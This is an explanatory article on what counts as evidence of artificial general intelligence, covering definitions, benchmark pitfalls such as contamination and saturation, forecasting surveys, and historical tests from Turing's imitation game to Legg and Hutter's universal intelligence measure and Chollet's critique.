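# What counts as evidence of artificial general intelligence, and how the meaning of the term has changed

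## What evidence of general intelligence would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that can handle a broad range of tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which engineers build or train for one kind of task, such as playing chess, and which cannot do others. Most people who use the term take the human mind as their standard of breadth, since one person can learn to catch a ball, do arithmetic and run a market stall. Beyond that, researchers, companies and forecasters mostly disagree about how many tasks a general system must handle, how well it must handle them, and what observation would show that it does.

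Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under one family and failed under three. Under the fifth, it could not be settled without figures on how much human labour machines had replaced. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and a second rater might change one or two results, but they would probably still differ across the families because the definitions measure different things.

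### Breadth, performance and autonomy

Definitions of AGI tend to combine three properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Autonomy is how far it can work without a person directing it. OpenAI's charter includes all three when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could have any two of these properties without the third. For example, a system that gave excellent advice on every subject but acted only when consulted would have breadth and performance but very little autonomy.

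*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper proposing "Levels of AGI", separates breadth, performance and autonomy. It puts breadth and performance on a grid with two columns, narrow and general. The rows rise from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "Superhuman". A narrow system can be in the top row. AlphaFold is there because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence better than the world's best scientists. Autonomy has a separate scale, from tool to independent agent (a model that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal). Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to grant, so a system's autonomy in use is a poor guide to what it can do.

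A claim about performance must also specify which people the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so fluent, literate people set the standard for English writing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, objects that beating randomly selected people is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. These standards can differ greatly, since a program might know more tax law than nearly every adult but less than nearly every tax lawyer.

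Breadth is harder to define than it looks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a system's generality as its weighted average score across tasks. Formally, this is the expected value of *f(t)* under *Q*, where *f(t)* is the system's score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *Q* is a distribution that sets how much each task counts. They point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones, so they want evaluators to plot success against difficulty as well.

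Someone still has to choose *Q*, the weighting of the tasks. Weighting them by wages makes the formula a measure of economic usefulness, while giving equal weight to reasoning, memory and perception makes it more like a psychological test. The choice matters most for a system that is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, because changing the weights can then move its average a long way. Much of the disagreement over AGI is about *Q*, though few of the participants would describe it that way.

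### Five yardsticks

Five ways of judging a machine recur in the debate:

- Passing for human: people who converse with the machine cannot reliably tell it from a person.
- Matching the range of human abilities: the machine reaches a human level on every major mental faculty, such as reasoning, memory, attention and social understanding.
- Learning new skills efficiently: the machine masters unfamiliar tasks with little practice, as people do.
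- Doing paid work: the machine does most of the jobs, or most of the tasks within jobs, that employers pay people to do.
- Making discoveries: the machine produces new scientific or mathematical knowledge, with a Nobel-worthy result as one proposed mark.

A machine could do well by one of these and badly by another. Todd allows for systems that are superb at scientific research and useless at most other jobs. The sharpest conflict is between learning and the rest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmark scores measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Anyone who accepts this will want to know how a machine acquired its competence, while someone who cares about the effect on jobs may only need to know that the machine is competent.

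### Benchmarks, demonstrations and arguments

Benchmarks are one of three kinds of evidence people bring to the question. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks are valuable because a different team can rerun them on a different machine, but tasks with a clean scoring rule are often unlike the tasks people care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (neural networks that developers train to predict text, then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools). Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

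A demonstration is a single performance on something that matters in its own right. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a well-known proposal called the "coffee test", in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. A demonstration can show that a feat is possible, which is sometimes the point in dispute, but it is little evidence of how often the feat succeeds. A company that shows one success may have had forty failures, so the audience would need to know how many attempts failed.

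Conceptual arguments concern what "general intelligence" means, or what anything that had it would have to be like. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. No score could refute this claim directly. Even if she is right, researchers can still measure how broadly a system performs, because Dhar and colleagues show that doing so does not require assuming that a single inner quality called intelligence explains the result.

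Morris and colleagues write that finding tasks people can typically do but a system cannot do adequately is enough to show that the system falls short of a given level. Passing tests is weaker evidence that it has reached the level, because nobody can list every task. They propose to keep adding new tasks and to treat a system as general once it passes the large majority. They don't set a percentage, but they expect it to be below 100, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

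### How a score can mislead

Every test of general intelligence uses a measurable task as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. It uses answers to these problems as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a program checks whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. An exam can be valid in this sense for people but not for machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is part of the reason an employer can learn something from a candidate's exam results. Many psychologists attribute this pattern to a single statistical factor, g. A machine's abilities may not be correlated in the same way. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe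 Institute, argues in Scientific American that a machine's score on the bar exam need not mean it can do what a person with a similar score could do. Only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

One rough check on tests that supposedly measure the same thing is whether their results agree. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that scored higher on one did not reliably score higher on the other. This counts against treating the two as interchangeable, but it does not show which of them, if either, tracks intelligence, and voters' preferences are hardly a neutral standard for deciding that.

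Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorized answer while appearing to work it out. Bean and colleagues report that models scored significantly lower on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, and contamination is the likely cause. The standard precaution is to keep test questions private.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is a familiar example. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks with the gap that statistical noise alone might produce, and found nearly half of the benchmarks saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the questions private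 seemed to do little to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a test was valid, its saturation means that machines can now do the task.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which would measure skill at searching if the harness included internet search. They still recommend judging the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. They also recommend giving the human volunteers the same tools. They concede the awkward result that a model seems to grow more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

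### What a passed test is worth

All of these problems affect the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a system is general than if it is narrow. An example with invented numbers shows how the ratio works.

Suppose that, before any test, the odds that a system is general are 1 to 9, or one chance in ten, and that 90% of general systems would pass a certain test but only 5% of narrow ones would. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, which is 18. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 18, raising them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1 in favour of generality.

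Out of 200 such systems, 20 are general and 180 are narrow. Eighteen of the general systems and nine of the narrow ones pass, so two-thirds of the passes come from general systems.

Now suppose researchers discover that narrow programs can pass the same test 60% of the time, perhaps by using a trick nobody had thought of. The ratio falls to 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Of the 180 narrow systems, 108 now pass, along with the same 18 general ones, so the odds that a system that passes is general are only 1 to 6. The machine's performance is the same as before, but it is weaker evidence of general intelligence because researchers now know that narrow programs can often match it.

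| Invented example | Narrow systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Odds after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first believed | 5% | 18 | 2 to 1 | about 1 to 86 |
| After the discovery | 60% | 1.5 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 36 |

A critic can reasonably admire a test before a machine passes it and discount it afterwards. Chess is the standard example, because a program that could do nothing else mastered it. Evidence of contamination also justifies a discount, because memorised answers let narrow systems pass. The discount should apply to every system that took the test, including those the critic likes.

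Discounting becomes evasion when critics lower the ratio without having learned anything new about narrow systems. A critic can't simply assume that a machine that passed is narrow and conclude that narrow machines can pass, because the test was meant to help decide whether the machine is narrow. The critic needs separate grounds for calling it narrow, such as its failure on easy tasks of other kinds or a steep fall in its score when someone rewords the questions. A critic may also decide that the test was aimed at the wrong quality. That can be a fair point, but it changes the definition, and an honest critic would announce the change and say what would count as evidence from then on.

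People on both sides also tend to forget to ask how large the discount should be. A pass with a ratio of 1.5 is still some evidence, because the ratio is above 1. Passes on seven independent tests of that strength would multiply to about 17, nearly the ratio the original test was thought to have. But the tests may not be independent. If one body of training data helps a model pass all seven, the seven passes may be worth little more than one. A long list of high scores therefore shows less than the multiplication suggests, unless the tests differ in ways that a single shortcut could not cover.

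### Why a date needs a definition

Forecasts of AGI depend on all of these choices. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and those answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

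An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues call the gap of about 70 years surprising. They cannot say what caused it. The wording of the questions may have affected the answers, or respondents may have pictured physical work in one case and not in the other. A journalist could cite the same survey to report that experts expect AGI in 2047 or in 2116.

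A more exact definition helps, but it makes the answer depend on the definition's details. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research survey that ran in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they did, expected this to happen by 2050. Lowering the bar from the 90th percentile to the median worker, or dropping the cost limit, would make the definition easier to meet and presumably make the expected date earlier.

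Forecasters may also be predicting dates for different stages. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. But Sarma and colleagues find that even people who share a definition and the same data predict very different dates.

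## Early tests of machine intelligence and the coining of the term, 1950 to 2018

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test of machine intelligence is also one of the first. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would have required defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which Turing thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

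Turing's imitation game has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them questions, reads their typed answers, and then says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the 1950 paper, a man takes the woman's part, which brings the game closer to what most people now call the Turing test, where the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, notes that Turing had described a restricted form of the test in an earlier paper, "Intelligent Machinery".

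The answers are typed so that the interrogator cannot judge by appearance or voice, and the questions can be about almost anything. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

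Turing saw a difficulty in testing a machine's intelligence by asking it to imitate a person. A man who pretended to be a computer would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise think in its own way and fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play the imitation game well. A pass was therefore supposed to be strong evidence of intelligence, and a failure only weak evidence against it. Morris and colleagues' rule for their levels of AGI instead treats failure at typical human tasks as decisive and a pass as provisional.

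Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The Manchester computer of the time held about 165,000 digits. Turing offered the implied 30% error rate as a forecast, though people have often treated it as a pass mark. His standard was whether the interrogator was wrong as often with the machine as with the man. He also predicted that by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

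Contests based on the game were mostly discouraging. From 1990 the businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could pass. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, winning would have meant something like fooling half the judges in 30 minutes of free conversation, with sound and pictures to interpret. No program had come close. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter complained in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the most successful entrants concentrated on faking human fallibility. In at least one Turing test, judges mistook a human for a machine. One explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

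The encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence* records that in 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of judges that it was human, which matched Turing's figure. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy. Judges presumably forgive a child for ignorance and strange replies, so it needed much less ability than it would have needed to pass as an adult. Finding that a program can pass this way lowers the test's likelihood ratio, which makes a pass weaker evidence of intelligence. The finding casts less doubt on longer games with expert judges, or on the stricter three-party version that a language model passed in 2025.

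### Searle's room and Block's table

A more basic objection is that no amount of conversation could show that a machine thinks. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made a version of it in 1949, when he said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem by adopting the "polite convention" that everyone does. He also compared the game to an oral exam, in which a teacher asks follow-up questions to find out whether a student has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion". He did not think Jefferson would call a machine's answers an easy contrivance if it could defend its choice of words in a sonnet under questioning.

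The most famous version of the objection comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back symbols that they read as perfectly good answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough by itself for intentionality, the property of being about something that thoughts have.

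The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies. The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the machinery, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Supporters of the robot reply would put the program in a robot whose cameras and limbs connected its symbols to things in the world. Searle answered that the cameras' output would reach him as more symbols. The other minds reply, which is close to Turing's, is that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should treat a machine the same way. Searle thought this changed the subject from what understanding is to how anyone detects it.

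Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's argument succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. The argument matters less for AGI than its fame suggests, because Searle grants from the start that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would. The room therefore already has the performance that most definitions of AGI require, at least in conversation. Someone could accept his conclusion completely and still call a machine AGI under a definition based on what it can do. Legg and Hutter take roughly this position. They say that understanding matters only to the extent that it affects measurable performance, and that they aren't sure how to define it if it has no measurable effect.

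In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block raised a problem for anyone who relies on tests of intelligence. As Legg and Hutter describe it, he imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. The machine doesn't reason, but it behaves exactly like one that does, so no test of outward behaviour could tell them apart.

Block's table would need an entry for every possible conversation so far, because the right reply often depends on what people have said earlier. If an interrogator chose from only 1,000 questions at each turn, ten turns would require about 10^30 entries. Nobody could build such a machine. So although Block's argument shows that passing the test doesn't prove intelligence, a pass is still strong evidence in practice, because a real machine that passed would have to be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

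Legg and Hutter's own reply is that if a machine really does succeed in a huge range of situations, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They also mention a proposal by the computer scientist David Dowe to require a machine to hold its knowledge in compressed form, which would exclude the table. An examiner would then have to look inside the machine, so the test would no longer depend on behaviour alone.

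Block's lookup table becomes practical once someone fixes the questions in advance. For a benchmark with 1,000 published questions, the table needs only 1,000 entries. Contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data, is a milder version of the same problem. It is one reason why fooling an interrogator who can ask anything is harder than passing a printed exam.

### Chess and the AI effect

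Chess offered a test that needed no human judges, who could be deceived. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". MIRI quotes this and the caution they added a little later, that there might be a trick that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg. It would be quite unlike the human method, but very effective and perhaps very simple. A machine using such a trick might play excellent chess without helping anyone understand the human mind, though the three men saw no such trick in sight.

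As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. Other researchers expected a wider range of abilities. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight.

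IBM's Deep Blue, which relied heavily on search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program of this type considers each legal move, each possible reply, and so on, as far ahead as time allows. It then scores the resulting positions and chooses the move that leads to the best outcome the opponent cannot prevent. Speed matters because a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which means there are about 810,000 ways for the next four moves to go. Legg and Hutter write that playing chess "can be largely reduced to brute force search".

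Newell, Shaw and Simon had recognized 39 years before Deep Blue's match with Kasparov that a machine might play excellent chess by a method as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg. Search on fast hardware turned out to be rather like that. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if someone had changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers reworked it. People who refused to call Deep Blue generally intelligent therefore had a good reason, and they were not changing the standard after the loss, because Newell, Shaw and Simon had given that reason before the match. If those three made a mistake, it was to think such a method unlikely.

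Even so, many AI researchers saw the reaction to Deep Blue as part of a pattern they call the AI effect: people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The observation is at least as old as Turing's paper. He wrote that if someone claimed a machine could do something supposedly impossible and then described how, listeners would not be impressed. They would assume that the method, whatever it was, must be mechanical and therefore "really rather base". Legg and Hutter give the example of memory and numerical calculation, which people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence. These tasks are trivial for a computer and no longer seem to test its intelligence meaningfully.

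Turing's remark helps separate two easily confused complaints. The first is that the machine's method is mechanical. This is true of every machine, even one that could do everything a person can, so it can't show whether a machine is general. The second is that the method works only for chess, which is true of Deep Blue but need not be true of the next machine.

MIRI describes a case from after Deep Blue where the second complaint also applies. An AI scientist in the 1960s might well have thought that a self-driving car would mean AGI had arrived, since it has to act quickly in a complicated and unpredictable world. Google's engineers got their car to work partly by mapping nearly every road in great detail beforehand. The car was impressive, but those maps are not much use for anything except driving.

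### The origin of the term AGI

By the time of Deep Blue's victory, most AI researchers were working on particular tasks. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that the field's founders had wanted a machine with the broad abilities of a person, and that their successors had "largely settled" for narrow AI. Their second example was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011 but would have needed significant reprogramming to do insurance or call-centre work. Researchers who still wanted to build a machine with broad abilities needed a name for that goal.

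The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not be modelled on the brain.

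Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* warns that fully automated factories, especially ones that could copy themselves, would let a country build up its arsenal so fast that its rivals would feel pressure to strike first. This danger depended on whether machines could take over the work, and hardly at all on whether they had minds. That criterion is already close to the economic definitions of artificial general intelligence that became popular later.

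The term did not spread from Gubrud's use of it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but preferred it to the alternatives, and the book came out under that title in 2005. He learned only some years later that Gubrud had already used the term.

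One of the alternatives was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used for much the same idea. Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. First, it implied that existing systems were "weak AI", which he considered needlessly insulting because some of them, such as the chess program Deep Blue, were rather strong at their tasks. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim, attacked by Searle, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The word "general" avoided that argument and also recalled g, the psychologists' term for a general factor of intelligence.

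Goertzel acknowledged problems with the name "AGI". He wrote that no real system will ever be completely general, since each will solve some kinds of problem better than others, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. But he thought some systems could be more general than others, which makes generality a matter of degree. The name suggests instead that a machine either is or isn't an AGI.

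MIRI's post shows how hard it can be to distinguish general intelligence from a collection of narrow skills. It describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs and would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. An individual person is also very good at only a few tasks, and mediocre or terrible at most. The difference, according to MIRI, is that the Kludge AI would not necessarily be able to solve fairly arbitrary new problems, or to use what it had learned in one area to get better at another. Someone who looked only at its scores could easily miss this difference.

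### Jobs, coffee and a university degree

People who wanted to build AGI also wanted a way to recognise it, and few of them were satisfied with Turing's imitation game. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) summarises critics' objections that the game is too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world. Several of the proposed replacements required the machine to carry out a task in the world.

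Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed the employment test in 2005. In a passage that the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, he wrote that AI programs would pass if they could "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines did acceptably. His sample from a list of American job classifications included paralegals, computer programmers and financial examiners, but also dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied that human-level AI meant being able to do them all.

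Nilsson later relaxed one condition, requiring only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers used them to replace people. He did so partly because many of the jobs would probably disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making had. This makes the test fairer but harder to run, because layoffs are easier to observe than capabilities. MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, and admits that probably no single person could pass them all.

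The employment test also fails to distinguish a single general system from a thousand specialised programs that each do one job, since the fraction of jobs done could be the same. Nilsson seems to have noticed this problem. According to Adams and colleagues, he argued against building specialised programs and in favour of "general-purpose, educable systems" that would start with little built in and could learn any of the jobs. OpenAI adopted a similar standard to the employment test in its 2018 charter, which defined AGI by economically valuable work.

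The coffee test comes from a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Adams and colleagues turned this into a test with rules. The robot starts at the front door, knocks or rings, and explains itself to a householder who has agreed to the experiment but has no connection with the team. It must find the kitchen and everything it needs to make coffee, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

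They chose the task because the robot has to discover the problems for itself, such as filters in the wrong cupboard or a pot with a strange lid. They estimated that a ten-year-old could manage in most homes after a week of watching and practising in different ones. They also thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only reasonably economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore.

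They may be right, but Newell, Shaw and Simon made the same sort of judgment about chess when they could see no trick to it. A company that filmed thousands of people making coffee in thousands of kitchens might train a robot that was very good at making coffee but bad at other chores, such as laundry. A tester could guard against this by choosing the chore at random on the day of the test.

Goertzel's robot college student test, from 2012, is more demanding. He would accept that people had created AGI when a robot could enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans", and get its degree. The requirement to take classes this way excludes a machine that already knows the syllabus and only sits the exams. A degree also requires several years of learning in many different settings, which a single exam result does not measure.

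MIRI ranked these tests from what it considered easiest to hardest: the Turing test under Loebner Prize rules, the coffee test, the degree test and the employment test. The author leaned towards the employment test, but expected to choose a new working definition within the next 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on people at all. A ten-year-old, a judge or a list of American jobs is a peculiar standard for a machine with different senses and a different body, and for a fly or a dog as well. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others and reduced them to one sentence, which says that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

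Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent receives next, given the history.
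- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total can never exceed 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, which they call the reference machine.
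- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A simple environment is a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the player gets a reward for each correct guess of the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any puzzle, game or job can take this form, with the environment providing rewards for whatever counts as success.

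Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra binary digit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial exists that produces the same four numbers and then 58. Because 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that a preference for simplicity is part of being intelligent. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that have this preference.

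For example, suppose the sum covers only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A generalist that earns 0.5 in each scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or 0.4375. A specialist that earns 1 in the simplest and nothing in the other two scores 0.5, more than the generalist, even though the measure was designed to reward breadth.

Now suppose someone measures complexity on a different reference machine, where the environment in which the specialist does best needs the longest program of the three, and the environment that used to be most complex needs the shortest. The ranking of the two agents reverses, even though neither agent has changed.

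| Agent | Reward in environments A, B and C | Score if the complexities are 1, 2 and 3 | Score if the complexities are 3, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Changing the reference machine can increase an environment's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. They expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and sensible machines. But they conceded that the order of two agents can change. In the toy case, a shift of two bits was enough to change it. They also conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to pick out one machine as the right one.

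The formula is structured much like the weighted average that Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard later used to define generality, and it weights each task by its simplicity. Legg and Hutter hoped this would avoid weights that reflect a particular culture or species. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. A person may care more about some complicated environments, such as a hospital, than about a great many simple ones.

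Legg and Hutter's formula gives Deep Blue a low score, as they intended. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue would score little in other environments. They calculated that it would rank below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. They also wondered whether a person's universal intelligence might not be especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for human senses.

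Nobody can check this, because no computer can calculate Υ exactly. To know K for an environment, one must rule out every program shorter than the shortest one found. Some of these would never finish, and Turing had proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. A search can therefore find a short program, but it can't always establish that no shorter one would work. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

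Legg and Hutter suggested approximating it by generating a large sample of environments at random, running the agent in each, and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". Any such test brings back the problem of sampling, since an agent may do well in the environments generated for the test and badly in others.

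They also had to decide whether efficiency should count. Goertzel, whom MIRI quotes, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments "using limited computational resources". Legg and Hutter left resources out of their definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the person. They did want to reward an agent that learns quickly from what it has seen, and they thought their formula already did.

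## Learning efficiency against broad exam scores, 2019 to 2022

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on what it achieves, without penalizing it for knowledge its designers built in. The AI researcher François Chollet objected to this kind of measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Over the next three years, OpenAI and DeepMind built systems that could do far more kinds of task than earlier ones, and many people took that breadth as evidence of progress towards AGI, regardless of how the systems had acquired it.

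### How developers can buy skill

If a person plays excellent chess, we can safely assume they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used some general ability to learn it. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines, because developers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data.

Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. He thinks this program could master any video game if it had unlimited training data. It resembles Block's lookup table but is more practical, and it has almost no ability to deal with anything new.

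OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, was a real case with some of the same weaknesses. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet uses the same reasoning to answer complaints about the AI effect. He attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the engineers who worked out how to write it, and sees the program as only their product. On this view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. Chollet places even the coffee test in the middle of his scale, as a sign of flexibility within one kind of activity. He reserves "general intelligence" for the ability to handle tasks that share only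 abstract features with anything encountered before.

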